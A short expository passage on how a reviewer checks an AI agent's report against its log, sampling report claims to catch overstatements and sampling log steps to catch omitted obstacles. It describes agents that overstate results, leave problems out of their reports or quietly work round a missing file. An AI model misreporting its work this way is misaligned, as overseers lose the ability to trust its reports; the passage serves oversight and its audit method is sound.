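Reviewers need different samples to find overstatements and omissions. To catch overstatements, a reviewer can pick claims from the report and check them against the log. If 16% of the claims are wrong, as the experts judged in Admoni and colleagues' study, ten random claims have an 83% chance of including at least one error. But checking claims won't reveal an obstacle that the report never mentions. To find one, the reviewer has to pick steps from the log and check whether the report covers them. Steps with error messages are a good place to start, though an agent may also get round a missing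 file without triggering an error. Asking the agent whether anything went wrong is quicker, but the answer comes from the same system that left the problem out of its report.
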